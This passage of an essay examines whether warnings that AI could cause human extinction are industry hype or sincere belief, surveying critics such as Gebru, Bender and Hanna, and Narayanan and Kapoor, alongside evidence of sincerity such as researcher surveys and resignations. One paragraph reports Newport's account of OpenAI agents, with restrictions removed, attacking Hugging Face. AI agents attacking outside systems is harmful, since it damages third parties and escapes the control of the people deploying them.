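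That figure is a guess, and the paper's argument could hold even if it is right. Gebru and Torres acknowledge that many people who work on AGI do not hold these views and may never have come across them. Their claim is about the people who set the goals and pay for the work, all of whom could be among that 20% of a company's staff. Some people have also accepted the label. Torres (2023), in *The Acronym Behind Our Wildest AI Dreams and Nightmares*, notes that Marc Andreessen's Twitter profile for a while described him as a "TESCREAList".

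A harder problem is that people inside the bundle disagree about whether to build AGI at all. Yudkowsky thinks AGI will almost certainly kill everyone, and has endorsed military strikes on rogue data centres as a last resort. "Effective accelerationists" want AGI as soon as possible and say that any delay will lead to deaths. Torres answers that both sides imagine the same future of digital minds and space colonies, and differ mainly over how likely AGI is to kill everybody first. This fairly describes what they hope for, but someone who puts that likelihood at 1% will want opposite laws from someone who puts it at 99%, and a legislator can't tell from a shared label which view a person holds.

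Another familiar objection is that an idea's origins do not show whether it is false. Galton pioneered correlation and regression, basic statistical tools that researchers who study racial bias in AI use every day. *Views on AI aren't binary* (2023) applies a version of this point to AI safety by separating a concept from people's conceptions of it. Everyone can value justice while disagreeing about what it requires. Similarly, the ideas that Gebru and Torres attack belong to one conception of AI safety, with its own view of AGI's place in history, and a critic can reject that conception and still want AI to be safe.

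Gebru and Torres could reply that they set out to explain why people want AGI, not to refute a prediction about it. That defence is reasonable, but it limits how the paper can be used against the warnings. People can fear extinction without counting Bostrom's 10^58 digital people. Some leading figures put the chance of an existential catastrophe this century at 16 to 20% or more, and a risk anywhere near that size would alarm someone who cared only about people alive today. The professors at Chinese universities who signed the 2023 statement probably did not get their concern from the Extropians.

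### Believers with something to sell

The paper also creates a problem for Gebru's own argument. If the leaders of AI companies sincerely believe a machine god is coming, their warnings are not simply a sales trick. Duran, who had asked her about marketing, also credited her with explaining the "cult-like behavior" of technology executives. That phrase implies that the executives believe their own claims, which advertisers don't need to do.

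Some of Gebru's allies choose the first explanation. Wallens (2026) argues in *Red Lines* that industrialists' claims about a rogue AI apocalypse conceal reactionary aims. Torres has gathered evidence against this explanation. On 5 October 2026 Musk wrote on X that spreading superintelligence to the stars would be "a great success condition for a biological bootloader". A bootloader is a small program that starts a computer and then hands control to a larger one. Torres reports in *Would the Singularity Foment War?* (2026) that many readers took Musk to mean that AI should replace humanity. He may have been trying to provoke people, but such a statement would be unlikely to help him sell them anything.

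Maréchal (2026), in *What Policymakers and the Public Need to Know*, calls the promise of AGI typical Silicon Valley hype, but says that this hype is "grounded in a particular set of beliefs". *The Compulsory Imaginary* (2026) sets aside the question of sincerity and studies the effects of the story told about AGI. In a 2024 essay, Altman traced a path from melted sand to computer chips to ever more capable AI. Whether or not he believes it, this story makes decisions by particular firms and investors look like a natural course of history that nobody chose or can sensibly oppose.

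The beliefs alone can't explain why some people who hold them found companies to build AGI, because others who hold them oppose building it. *Tracing the Techno-Supremacy Doctrine* (2025) observes that longtermism can motivate criticism of AI or reinforce the pursuit of AGI. In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, Bostrom wrote that the default outcome of a badly designed AGI was "doom", but he still wanted people to build a well-designed one. Yudkowsky began from much the same ideas and now wants everyone to stop, with air strikes if necessary.

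Self-interest is a plausible explanation for why people who fear AGI still build it. People who conclude that the careful must build AGI first can gain a salary, a staff and a great deal of attention by acting on that belief, while those who conclude that nobody should build it will not start companies for investors to fund. Over some years, the heads of the leading companies will mostly be sincere people whose beliefs happen to suit their interests. *Whose Safety?* (2026) describes this result, in which members of the bundle continue to develop AGI and their fear of an apocalypse "animates their quest to develop it first". Musk called AGI the "biggest existential threat" in 2014, helped to found OpenAI the next year, signed the pause letter in 2023 and founded his own AI company, xAI, within months.

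This combination of belief and interest is more plausible than either explanation alone, but it means that an executive's profits are not evidence of insincerity. Like Gebru's reading of the share offerings, it also risks explaining everything, because whatever an executive does at a loss can be attributed to belief and whatever he does at a profit to greed. To be testable, it has to predict what executives will do when belief and interest conflict. If interest outweighs belief, they will warn about AGI in general but resist any rule that would slow their own company more than its rivals.

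Money may also now drive the race more than belief does. Open Philanthropy's grant to OpenAI was $30 million, while Microsoft's investment had reportedly reached $10 billion by 2023, more than 300 times as much. Microsoft's shareholders can want a return on that investment whatever they believe about posthumans. Gebru and Torres make a good case that people with unusual beliefs started the leading AI companies, but they have much less evidence that those beliefs explain the size of the industry today.

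In *The Overton Window Shifts Toward TESCREAL* (2026), Torres announced plans for an "anti-TESCREAL institute" and hopes to influence progressives newly elected to Congress, who might want to hear about the ideologies behind the race to build AGI. If those beliefs still drive the race, exposing them could help. But if most of the money now comes from investors who have never heard of cosmism, persuading Congress that Bostrom is wrong about digital people will not slow the race, and the liability laws Gebru wants would do more.

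## Other critics of AI hype and how their arguments differ

Many critics of "AI hype" think that AI companies exaggerate but do not accept Gebru's reading of the extinction warnings, let alone her account of the history of eugenics. They disagree about who exaggerates, who gains from it and what governments should do, and some want the opposite of what she wants.

### Criticism that repeats the sales pitch

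Lee Vinsel, a professor of science, technology and society at Virginia Tech, published the essay *You're Doing It Wrong* in 2021, before ChatGPT existed. He argued that many academics and journalists took companies' boasts at face value and turned them into warnings of disaster. His term for this, "criti-hype", means criticism that depends on the hype it attacks and adds to it, and it has become one of the most popular ideas in this debate. One of his examples was Shoshana Zuboff, who writes about "surveillance capitalism" and who, according to UMBAU's *Don't Believe the (Criti)-hype*, often reproduces marketing claims uncritically. If a company tells advertisers that it can steer people's behaviour, a critic who warns that it is abolishing free will makes that claim more convincing.

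Vinsel borrowed the historian David Brock's distinction between "wishful worries", problems it would be nice to have, and the "actual agonies" of the present. *To Be, Or Not To Be?* (2024), a paper on regulating AI products that cannot do what their makers claim, applies this distinction to software that supposedly reads people's emotions. Early drafts of the European Union's AI Act addressed mass emotional manipulation, which the paper classes as a wishful worry. Campaigners then persuaded legislators to focus on the harm such software actually does. A rule against mass manipulation would not have helped a job applicant whom the software had wrongly marked as nervous.

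The term "criti-hype" has since acquired a second meaning. In 2023 the UMBAU essay applied it to newspapers that had repeated the pause letter's claims, which is close to what Vinsel intended. But in Vice's *Big Tech Wants You to Think AI Will Kill Us All*, the presenter introduced criti-hype as what people tell you "when they're selling something". This turned Vinsel's charge that critics were gullible into a charge that companies were running a sales campaign. You can show that a critic is gullible by comparing her description of a product with what the product does, but to show that a warning is a sales technique, you also have to show that somebody buys because of it.

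Both charges also assume that the technology falls short of what companies claim. If a system works as advertised, a critic who repeats the company's claims is describing it accurately, so an accusation of criti-hype that was fair in 2021 may not be fair in 2026.

### How promises attract money before there is a product

Sociologists were studying technological promises long before the current AI boom, and in 2002 some of them formed the Expectations Network. They were interested in fields such as stem cells and nanotechnology, which had many visionary claims and few products. Early hype in such fields is often "vastly disproportionate to eventual outcomes", according to the network's *About the network*.

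They ask what effects a forecast has now and set aside whether it will come true. Brown and Michael (2003), in *A Sociology of Expectations*, describe this as looking *at* the future instead of *into* it. They draw on Harro van Lente, who treats a technological promise as a kind of unspoken contract that can "mobilise attention, guide efforts and legitimate actions". For example, a scientist promises a cure, and a funder who believes the promise pays for a laboratory. The scientist now owes the funder results, and rival funders, afraid of missing out, pay for laboratories of their own. Jobs and reputations soon depend on the promise, even though no cure exists yet.

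Brown and Michael studied xenotransplantation, the use of animal organs in human patients. They collected documents going back two decades or more, interviewed researchers, surgeons and policymakers, and held focus groups with members of the public. Those involved in the field had to worry that a patient's body would reject an organ from an animal too unlike the patient, and that an animal too similar might pass on a disease. Brown and Michael wanted to know how people remembered earlier promises about the field and used those memories when making new promises.

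They also say that people further from the research tend to play down its uncertainties. AI doesn't fit this pattern well, since some of the boldest forecasts come from people who build the systems. Those people also have shares to sell, which could explain their boldness even if they know no more than anyone else.

This research supports part of Gebru's argument, because it shows in detail how talk about the future can attract money and allies in the present. It also limits what she can conclude from that. One of Brown and Michael's examples of influential language is Al Gore's "information superhighway", which gave the internet momentum, and the internet did arrive. Both true and false promises have to attract money before there is a product, so we can't judge whether a promise is true by its success with investors.

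Thais (2024), in *Misrepresented Technological Solutions in Imagined Futures*, argues that AI researchers play a central role in AI hype. When people overestimate a technology, she argues, the public may get dangerous products, scientists may neglect other lines of research and governments may adopt harmful policies. Her argument resembles Gebru's complaint about "aspirational naming", and it extends the blame well beyond a few chief executives.

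### Doomers, boosters and *The AI Con*

Bender and Hanna make the argument closest to Gebru's in their 2025 book, *The AI Con*. Bender wrote the Stochastic Parrots paper with Gebru, Hanna is DAIR's director of research, and Gebru's praise is on the book's back cover. The New Books Network's *Emily M. Bender on AI Hype*, an interview by Vinsel, lists Bender as a member of DAIR too. These critics have helped one another develop their ideas, so their agreement should count for less than agreement among strangers.

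The book opens in late 2023 at a forum that Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, held for AI experts. He asked each of them for their "p(doom)", the probability that AI will kill everyone, and the answers ranged from 0 to 90%. Bender and Hanna regard such figures as fantasy and contrast them with the experience of Porcha Woodruff, whom Detroit police arrested in February 2023 because a face-recognition system had matched her to footage of a car thief. Woodruff was eight months pregnant, while the thief was not visibly pregnant. The police held her for eleven hours, and she began having contractions during that time.

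Bender and Hanna define hype as making something seem so important that you must buy it or invest in it at once or miss out. They think "AI" is itself a marketing term, since it covers programs with little in common. They prefer "automation" and ask what a program automates: decisions about people, classification, recommendations, transcription or translation, or the generation of text and images. They believe the shared label gives each product some of the others' prestige. Someone impressed by a fluent chatbot may accept an unrelated program that decides who receives welfare benefits.

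This advice is useful whatever one thinks about extinction. Bender and Hanna still approve of some tools, such as spell-checkers and software that shows radiologists which part of an X-ray needs the closest look. In KQED's *Beyond the AI Hype Machine*, Bender also accepts automatic transcription, because the user can check it against the recording, but she sees no reasonable use for chatbots like ChatGPT.

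In the same interview she argued that "doomers", who expect AI to kill everyone, and "boosters", who expect it to solve every problem, hold the same position "with just a different twist at the end". She said both believe that AI is real, imminent and inevitable. That is true of some people in the industry, but not of the pause letter's signatories or Yudkowsky, who want governments to stop the work and would not campaign for that if they thought AI was inevitable. Hanna added that the two groups are often the same people, and gave the example of Daniel Kokotajlo, who led the writing of *AI 2027*, a scenario in which one of the two endings is human extinction. She said that he works at OpenAI, but he had left in 2024, the year before he published the scenario.

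Bender makes a more persuasive argument against what she calls "citations to the future", the habit of excusing a product's faults by describing what later versions will do. She said no one forgives a car for getting 35 miles to the gallon because a later model will get 50. She was wrong to add that AI is the only technology people judge this way, and Brown and Michael's patients waiting for pig organs are a counterexample. But her objection still holds, because a hospital or court that buys software has to use the version it bought.

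Bender and Hanna say that some sellers seem to believe their own marketing, but that this matters less than their ability to sell it. They therefore aim their remedies at the buyers. They recommend ridicule, labour organising and refusing to accept that any technology is inevitable. They practise the ridicule on a podcast, where they read inflated claims aloud and check the footnotes.

### The argument to end all other arguments

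Unlike Bender and Hanna, who concentrate on products, the AI Now Institute, a policy research organisation in New York, concentrates on how the promise of AGI affects political debate. In a 2025 chapter, its researchers call AGI "the argument to end all other arguments", by which they mean that a goal both vague and absolute can take priority over everything else. Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, for example, has dismissed worries about the climate effects of data centres by saying that people aren't set up to cooperate on climate change. On this reasoning, society should build more data centres and let AGI deal with the problem. The institute's researchers observe that earlier technology companies at least had to show how their product would solve the problem. They fear that governments could use the same logic to stop funding science, on the grounds that AGI would soon be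 making the discoveries.

They also ask who loses influence when people expect AGI to transform everything. Nurses have fought for a say in how hospitals use AI, and parents have fought face recognition in schools. But that expectation makes the people who understand the technology seem to be the experts on medicine and education as well. In an example the researchers give from chemistry, a team announced that an automated laboratory had discovered more than forty new materials, and two materials chemists then criticised the paper for overlooking systematic errors.

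In the chapter, the researchers write that warnings of extinction "coincidentally" also make AI look all-powerful and encourage the idea of an arms race with China. They compare this to the Streisand effect, in which an attempt to suppress something draws more attention to it. They also complain that the warnings have reduced a broad debate to a choice between speeding up and slowing down. This argument about effects is easier to defend than Gebru's claim about a coded message, because it would hold even if everyone who gave the warnings were sincere.

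However, most of the chapter's examples are promises. Its historical parallel is the Strategic Computing Initiative of the 1980s, on which the US government spent a billion dollars because it hoped for military advantage and feared Japanese competition. The programme got this money without any threat of human extinction, and it failed. Since hope and national rivalry were enough to secure funding then, it is unclear how much the extinction warnings add now.

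### Deep hype

In *Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence*, Belsunces Gonçalves (2025) offers an explanation for why AGI has attracted money for years. Ordinary hype fades when investors who hurried in before the opportunity closed are disappointed by the product and leave. He attributes AGI's persistence to "deep hype", long-lasting overpromising about the transformation of civilisation, set so far in an undefined future that nobody can check it now.

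Hype about AGI begins with the lack of an agreed definition, which lets a drug company, an army and a bank all expect it to serve their needs. It also makes failure harder to recognise than it would be for something with a definite purpose, such as insulin. Promoters then describe AGI through what Belsunces Gonçalves calls "sociotechnical fictions", which are scenarios, prototypes, metaphors and company documents that use the authority of science to present something imaginary as if it were on its way. These fictions are easier to produce than facts. Venture capitalists, who accept many failures in return for an occasional enormous success, encourage founders to promise too much and then fund them. Their money pays for real things, such as ChatGPT or the $500 billion data-centre project Stargate, which make the fictions more believable and so attract more money.

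He identifies nine kinds of uncertainty that sustain deep hype. Four concern AGI itself: what it is, what it is for, when it will arrive and what it will be worth. The other five concern its consequences for government, the economy, relations between states, human survival and ethics. Extinction is therefore only one of several sources of deep hype. He argues that fear of extinction lets technology leaders justify their control by presenting themselves as guardians of the future. One of his examples is Worldcoin, an identity and finance venture of Altman's. It is marketed as infrastructure for the age of AI, and the need for it would come from technology that Altman's other company, OpenAI, is building.

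Deep hype explains well why failed predictions do so little to weaken belief in AGI. But Belsunces Gonçalves assumes that AGI isn't feasible. A correct forecast of a large and poorly understood change would also be vague and attract speculators and money for real buildings. His evidence about dates doesn't quite fit his theory either. He writes of an "ever-receding technological horizon", but notes that Shane Legg of DeepMind in 2011 put the chance of AGI by 2028 at 50%, and that Demis Hassabis in 2025 expected it to begin in 2030. The forecasts were made fourteen years apart, but their dates differ by only two years. Both dates are also close enough that people can soon check them, which deep hype is supposed to prevent.

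### Sceptics who accept part of the argument

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, explain exaggeration about AI without accusing anyone of profiting from it. In their 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, they call AI a "normal technology", meaning one that, like electricity, can transform society but does so slowly and stays under human control. They object to utopian and dystopian forecasts because both treat AI as a separate species.

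Narayanan and Kapoor separate the invention of a method, the development of products that use it, and the adoption of those products, which all happen at different speeds. Factory owners saw little benefit from electricity for nearly forty years after Edison's first central power station, until they redesigned their buildings and the way people worked in them. In August 2024, 40% of American adults were using generative AI, but so infrequently that it accounted for only 0.5 to 3.5% of working hours. GPT-4 reportedly scored in the top tenth on the bar exam, but Narayanan and Kapoor think this reveals little about its ability to practise law, because the exam rewards recalling information, which language models are good at. On this view, much of the hype is a mistake in measurement, in which people see rapid progress in methods and assume that the economy will progress just as rapidly.

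They want governments to regulate dangerous uses, as financial regulators did when they set new limits on trading after automated trading contributed to a sudden market crash in 2010. Otherwise they recommend resilience, which means preparing institutions to withstand accidents and attacks. They think drastic measures against superintelligence would make things worse if AI turns out to be normal. In May 2026 they extended this argument in the Knight Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* They were replying to a writer who agrees that AI's economic effects look normal so far but would still let governments restrict what companies release. According to Stephen Downes, who disagrees with them, they object that such restrictions punish harms that nobody has yet demonstrated, limit the freedom of people who are not directly responsible, and bypass the normal processes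 of government.

*AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, a reply from the AI Futures Project team behind *AI 2027*, disputes six claims in Narayanan and Kapoor's essay, including that advanced AI will spread slowly and that superintelligence is "somewhere between meaningless and impossible". The main disagreement is over whether AI has to spread before it can do great harm. Narayanan and Kapoor believe that risks come mainly from deployment, so slow adoption gives society time. That is reasonable for job losses or bad medical software, but less reassuring for a system that causes damage while its makers are still testing it.

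Another sceptic, the computer scientist Cal Newport, describes in *Superintelligence is a Fairy Tale. But Chasing It Can Still Cause Harm* (2026) how OpenAI's experimental software agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, in the summer of 2026. By his account, OpenAI gave ordinary agents dangerous features, removed their restrictions and released them behind poor barriers because it wanted a good result on a hacking test. He compares this to putting a fleet of experimental self-driving cars on a motorway and hoping one gets far enough to win a contest.

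Newport thinks the companies have no idea how to build superintelligence and that larger language models won't get them there. He considers the possibility that OpenAI wanted a good score before selling shares, but says that the more he talks to people connected with the companies, the more he attributes their recklessness to sincere belief. People who think humanity's fate depends on winning a race will care less about what they damage on the way. He wants governments to intervene, and expects "more cyber mayhem than catastrophic risk" if they don't. He agrees with Gebru about the technology and the need for outside control, but his view contradicts the idea that the warnings are only marketing.

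Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor at New York University, also combines doubts about AGI with support for strict rules. At a Senate hearing on 16 May 2023, he sat beside Altman, who warned of the technology's dangers, and told the senators that AGI was some way off, "despite all of the media hype". But he also asked for safety reviews before companies release their products, and he had already signed the pause letter. Someone who thinks current AI is unreliable has a good reason to want it tested before release, whether or not it could become superintelligent.

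The science writer Philip Ball is closer to Gebru. His October 2026 article for Prospect, *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, responded to the alarm that followed the resignation of Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic. Coxon had accused the company, and OpenAI before it, of "gambling with our lives". Coxon's colleague Evan Hubinger put the chance of AI wiping out humanity within a decade at more than 10%. Ball was dismayed that journalists asked so little about where such claims came from. He argues that the industry has spent years promoting a myth of brilliant men whose inventions are beyond everyone else, so successfully that its leaders "now seem to believe this myth themselves".

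Ball says the real counter-argument concerns the framing, not the probabilities. That is a good reply to a television presenter who assumes that whoever builds a machine must know best, but it is an incomplete reply to Hubinger. He made a claim about whether people will die, and explaining how the public came to listen to him doesn't show that his estimate is wrong.

### The same charge from opponents of regulation

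Some of the most influential people who accuse AI companies of fearmongering want less regulation, and several of them come from the industry. In a June 2023 essay, *Why AI Will Save the World*, Marc Andreessen used an economist's story about Prohibition, in which Baptists wanted to ban alcohol because they thought it was evil and bootleggers wanted the ban because they could sell illegal drink. He compared people who sincerely fear AI to the Baptists, and compared chief executives who would make more money if regulation protected them from start-ups and open-source software to the bootleggers. In a manifesto later that year, he wrote that preventable deaths caused by slowing AI down were "a form of murder".

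Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, made a similar accusation on social media in October 2023. He wrote that Altman, Hassabis and Amodei were attempting regulatory capture, and warned that a handful of companies would control AI if they succeeded. In October 2025 David Sacks, then President Trump's adviser on AI, accused Anthropic of "a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". Senator Ted Cruz, who agrees with them on policy, championed a proposal in 2025 to stop US states from enforcing their own AI laws for ten years. The Senate rejected it 99 to 1.

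Gebru and Sacks both speak of regulatory capture, but they mean nearly opposite things by it. Gebru thinks the companies use fear to get weak, voluntary standards and escape liability, while Sacks thinks Anthropic uses it to get strict rules that smaller competitors can't afford to follow. The same law can't be both too weak to trouble the leading companies and so strict that it ruins everyone else, though a company might seek different things from different legislators. Deciding between the two accounts requires looking at which laws the companies have supported and opposed.

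| Group | What it says is exaggerated | Who benefits | What should be done |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vinsel | Critics' accounts of what a technology can do | Critics who want attention, and the companies whose claims they repeat | Study the harm that technology really does |
| Bender and Hanna | The intelligence of anything sold as "AI" | Sellers and their investors | Ridicule the claims, organise workers, reject inevitability |
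| AI Now Institute | The nearness and power of AGI | Companies that already control data and computing power | Give workers and the public a say |
| Belsunces Gonçalves | AGI's feasibility and its effect on civilisation | Venture capitalists and technology leaders | Restore democratic control over AI's future |
| Narayanan and Kapoor | The speed of AI's effects, and superintelligence | Nobody in particular | Build resilience, regulate dangerous uses, avoid drastic controls |
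| Marcus and Newport | What language models can become | AI companies, though Newport thinks they are sincere | Make the companies act responsibly by law |
| Ball | The industry's authority to predict the future | The AI industry | Challenge its framing |
| Andreessen, LeCun, Sacks and Cruz | The danger of AI | Leading companies that want protection from rivals | Avoid or block most new rules |

Opponents of regulation also have financial interests. Andreessen's firm invests in AI start-ups, and when LeCun made his accusation, Meta was giving away language models that a licensing system might have prevented it from releasing. A financial interest is no better a reason to dismiss Altman's warnings that AI is dangerous than to dismiss Andreessen's claims that it is safe.

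## The case that the warnings are sincere and do not come from the industry

In December 2024 the journalist Garrison Lovely collected what leaders of the biggest technology companies had said about the risk of extinction from AI, and most had dismissed it or played it down. If talk of extinction sold AI, these companies ought to have been the loudest in warning about it. Satya Nadella of Microsoft told WIRED in June 2023 that he was "not at all worried about AGI showing up, or showing up fast." In 2016 an interviewer asked Mark Zuckerberg of Meta whether fear of an AI takeover was valid or hysterical, and he chose "more hysterical". Jeff Bezos of Amazon called the idea of an AI overlord "overhyped". His successor as chief executive, Andy Jassy, praised generative AI at length in a 2024 letter to shareholders and did not mention extinction.

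Jensen Huang, whose company Nvidia makes most of the chips that train large models, may have gained more from the AI boom than anyone. Nvidia's market value rose from $421 billion to $3.4 trillion in the two years after ChatGPT's release. When a New Yorker writer told Huang in 2023 that he dreaded what AI would do to humanity, Huang compared the technology to a microwave oven and said he had never worried about it.

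Lovely did find exceptions. Musk had warned of extinction for a decade, Microsoft's chief technology officer had signed the 2023 statement, and Sundar Pichai of Google had conceded on television that humanity might lose control of AI. But Altman, whom critics accuse of hype more than almost anyone, had become quieter about the danger as OpenAI grew. In February 2015, months before he helped found the company, he wrote that superhuman machine intelligence was "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity". In November 2023, six months after signing the extinction statement, he said he didn't think everyone would go extinct. His 2024 essay on the coming age of intelligence does not mention extinction. Amodei published his most optimistic essay in October 2024, while Anthropic was raising money.

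Lovely attributes this to investors, lawyers and regulators, who put more pressure on a company as it grows and do not want to hear that its product might kill them. The economics writer Smith (2026) made the same point with an imaginary door-to-door salesman, whose "Cursed Microwave" cooks dinner perfectly, leaves the family unable to work again, and has a 2 to 25% chance of destroying the human race. Other industries have generally concealed their dangers. *How "existential risk" became the AI industry's most successful strategy* (Kayser-Bril, 2026) describes a meeting at the Plaza Hotel in New York in December 1953, where American cigarette executives decided to respond to the evidence against smoking by asking for more research.

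Kayser-Bril tells that story to argue the opposite, that AI companies have found a new strategy of flooding public debate with warnings about future risks. Critics can also explain why so few companies copied this strategy. A reputation for being the one careful company is valuable only while rivals lack it, so Anthropic could profit from warnings even if Meta and Nvidia would not. Altman's change of tone also fits an unflattering explanation. Fear helped OpenAI attract donors and idealistic researchers when it began as a nonprofit, but it did not help later, when OpenAI needed customers and friendly legislators. Lovely's survey is therefore stronger evidence against the claim that the technology industry as a whole promotes fear of extinction than against Gebru's claim about a few particular men.

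### A worry older than the companies

Katja Grace, who studies forecasts about AI, kept meeting people who thought AI executives had made up the danger to promote their products. She answered them with a year-by-year memoir, *AI risk was not invented by AI CEOs to hype their companies*. In 2009 she spent some months in California with people who were worried about AI, and there seemed to be about twenty of them in the area. In 2014 she was researching whether preparing early for a danger had ever helped, because most of the people around her thought AI wouldn't be dangerous for at least a decade. DeepMind was founded in 2010, OpenAI in 2015 and Anthropic in 2021.

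The record also covers some of the executives. *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, by the blogger Scott Alexander (2026), links to a 62-page transcript of a discussion on 27 October 2013, in which Amodei, Yudkowsky and others considered how to reduce the danger from superintelligence. Amodei did not work in the technology industry then. By 2017 he was an employee at OpenAI and told a podcast that he worked mainly on safety and hoped companies could cooperate. He hired a lawyer, Page Hedley, who proposed that OpenAI avoid an arms race by forming a coalition of laboratories. According to Hedley, Greg Brockman, now OpenAI's president, kept returning to other questions: "So how do we raise more money? How do we win?"

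That is good evidence that Amodei believed in the danger before he could profit from it, and that someone else at the top of an AI company cared more about money. It would therefore be a mistake to assume that every executive who has since used similar words is as sincere as Amodei.

Some people who worried about AI early on tried to stop the companies from starting. In *Isn’t this all just fear-mongering by AI leaders*, an online supplement to their book on superintelligence, Yudkowsky and Nate Soares recall telling Altman and Musk that founding OpenAI seemed foolish and likely to increase the danger. They also advised Amodei against his push to build ever larger models. According to the transcript at openparliament.ca, the AI researcher David Krueger told Canadian members of parliament that the theory that the warnings are public relations is "demonstrably false". Krueger says he was in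 the field long before OpenAI and Anthropic existed. He allowed that the executives might sometimes exaggerate to promote a product.

Krueger's concession matters because an old idea can still be put to a new use. One reader of Grace's post agreed that nobody had invented AI risk as hype, but asked whether companies were *using* it as hype and could not immediately say no. The people worried about AI were also never entirely separate from the industry. Grace first attended the Singularity Summit in 2009, and after the 2010 summit Hassabis approached Thiel for the money to start DeepMind. So the companies did not originate the worry, and to some extent they grew out of it. This rules out the cruder versions of the claim that the warnings are hype, but leaves Gebru and Torres's account of a shared ideology more or less intact.

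### Professors, regulators and paid influencers

Grace has also surveyed AI researchers since 2016. The 2024 round, which Alexander cites, had responses from 1,580 people who had presented papers at major AI conferences, most of them academics without a company affiliation. More than half gave at least a 10% chance that AI would cause human extinction or something similarly permanent and severe, and 72% wanted safety research to get more priority. Hinton and Bengio, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with LeCun for their work on deep learning, both began warning the public in 2023. Yudkowsky and Soares also cite Lina Khan, who had no AI product to sell and was not known for favouring technology companies. As head of the US Federal Trade Commission in 2023, she put the chance that AI would kill everyone at perhaps 15%.

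Alexander slightly overstates the two men's separation from the industry when he writes that neither Hinton nor Bengio was affiliated with a major AI company, since he has just said that Hinton resigned from Google. But Hinton resigned before he campaigned, and as a retired professor with a Turing Award, he has no obvious need to promote a product.

A critic might reply that academics have an interest in standing and influence. Researchers whose subject might end the world get invited to parliaments, and Thais had already argued that researchers share the blame for AI hype. This interest probably helps explain which researchers enjoy giving interviews, but it is less convincing as an explanation of their answers to a questionnaire that appears anonymous, because those answers don't bring them fame.

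The survey has other weaknesses. People who think about AI catastrophe may be more willing to answer questions about it, and respondents asked for a percentage will give one even if they have little basis for it. Hinton's estimates show how loose such figures are. Alexander quotes him as giving between 10 and 50%, Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* gives 10 to 20%, and in September 2026 he told the BBC that 10% seemed "not an unreasonable estimate" but that nobody really knew how to make a sensible one. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports that most AI experts in universities and industry see no scientific support for claims of *imminent* danger to the whole species. A researcher could agree with that and still answer 10% to Grace, who did not ask whether the danger was imminent. The survey shows that concern is common among people who don't run AI companies, but it can't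 show that their estimates are right.

The Inquirer describes another source of warnings, an eight-week fellowship that supported established online creators, including former climate activists and someone who used to make videos about books. In return, 60% of what they posted during those weeks had to concern AI's effects on society. Their posts covered both jobs and catastrophe. Although people who dislike the warnings can fairly point out that somebody is paying for them, the newspaper expected the videos to make trouble for political groups that have Silicon Valley's backing and want few restrictions on AI, which would be an odd result for a campaign on the industry's behalf.

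### What people gave up

Words alone are weak evidence of sincerity, so economists and biologists look for costly signals, acts that require a large sacrifice from anyone who doesn't believe what they are saying. Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024 and refused to sign a promise not to criticise it, although he thought refusing might cost him about $2 million in shares. He then started a nonprofit to warn about AI, and Alexander reports that Kokotajlo puts the chance of AI killing everyone at about 80%. Paul Christiano, who led OpenAI's work on alignment, left in 2021 to found a research nonprofit. Alexander says there are dozens of other examples.

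Some people gave up more than others in these departures. Someone who leaves a laboratory for a well-funded nonprofit gives up shares but keeps a salary, interesting work and the respect of friends who share the same fears. Many more employees stayed. Such sacrifices are good evidence that the speakers are not lying but much weaker evidence that they are right, since people have given up fortunes, and sometimes their lives, for false beliefs.

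The companies also send costly signals. They employ safety researchers, and PBS News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026) reports that in November 2026 Anthropic put off training its next model for at least six weeks. These signals are harder to interpret than a resignation, because safety work can pay for itself. While at OpenAI, Christiano pioneered training models on people's judgments of their answers. He meant this as alignment research, but it also helped turn text predictors into polite assistants that customers would pay for.

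The timing of the warnings doesn't settle much either, because the evidence from 2024 conflicts with the evidence from 2026. If the warnings were advertising, they should be loudest when the company needs money. Amodei's cheerful essay of 2024 counts against that explanation. But his gloomiest public writing, which came in the autumn of 2026, supports it, because Anthropic soon afterwards filed for a share offering that PBS News' *Anthropic files for potentially the biggest IPO ever* (2026) describes as potentially the largest in history.

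### Coxon, Hubinger and the week of 8 September 2026

Jacob Coxon announced his resignation from Anthropic on X on Tuesday 8 September. He was 27 and had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic working on pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of text. He accused both companies of "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence" and said he was leaving the industry. According to *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026), he called the companies' safety work inadequate for the pressure it was under, but did not call it fake. He argued that researchers could see the hazards but carried on because they thought a competitor would move faster if they stopped, and that private companies should not be making that decision alone.

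Coxon's posts reached more than 100 million people overnight. Expecting suspicion, he wrote that his fears were not a "marketing stunt". Fortune's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026) reports this denial and notes that sceptics see such warnings as a way to make AI products seem all-powerful. The following evening, Mills (2026) reported in *Scoop* that Coxon had given up his Anthropic shares to leave.

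Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, had by then replied publicly, "Jacob is correct here; we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans!" He put the chance at more than 10% within a decade. He thought Anthropic was trying its best, but said it had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence and was "not clearly on track" to have one.

Axios found that people widely saw Hubinger's post as either a disastrous public-relations blunder or calculated "fear marketing" ahead of the share offering. Stanciuc took it as candour, and described a trap in which everyone believes the risk is real and nobody thinks they can safely stop alone. Communication scholar Michael Serazio's *AI might "kill us all." That's still a savvy sales pitch* (2026) argued that a warning of extinction can also be a claim of extraordinary power. Bender had made the same argument in May, when she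 told the BBC that the companies' alarms were "just part of this pattern of unsubstantiated claims of power" (quoted in Tech Policy Lab's *AI companies distracting with fear-mongering, Faculty Associate says*, 2026).

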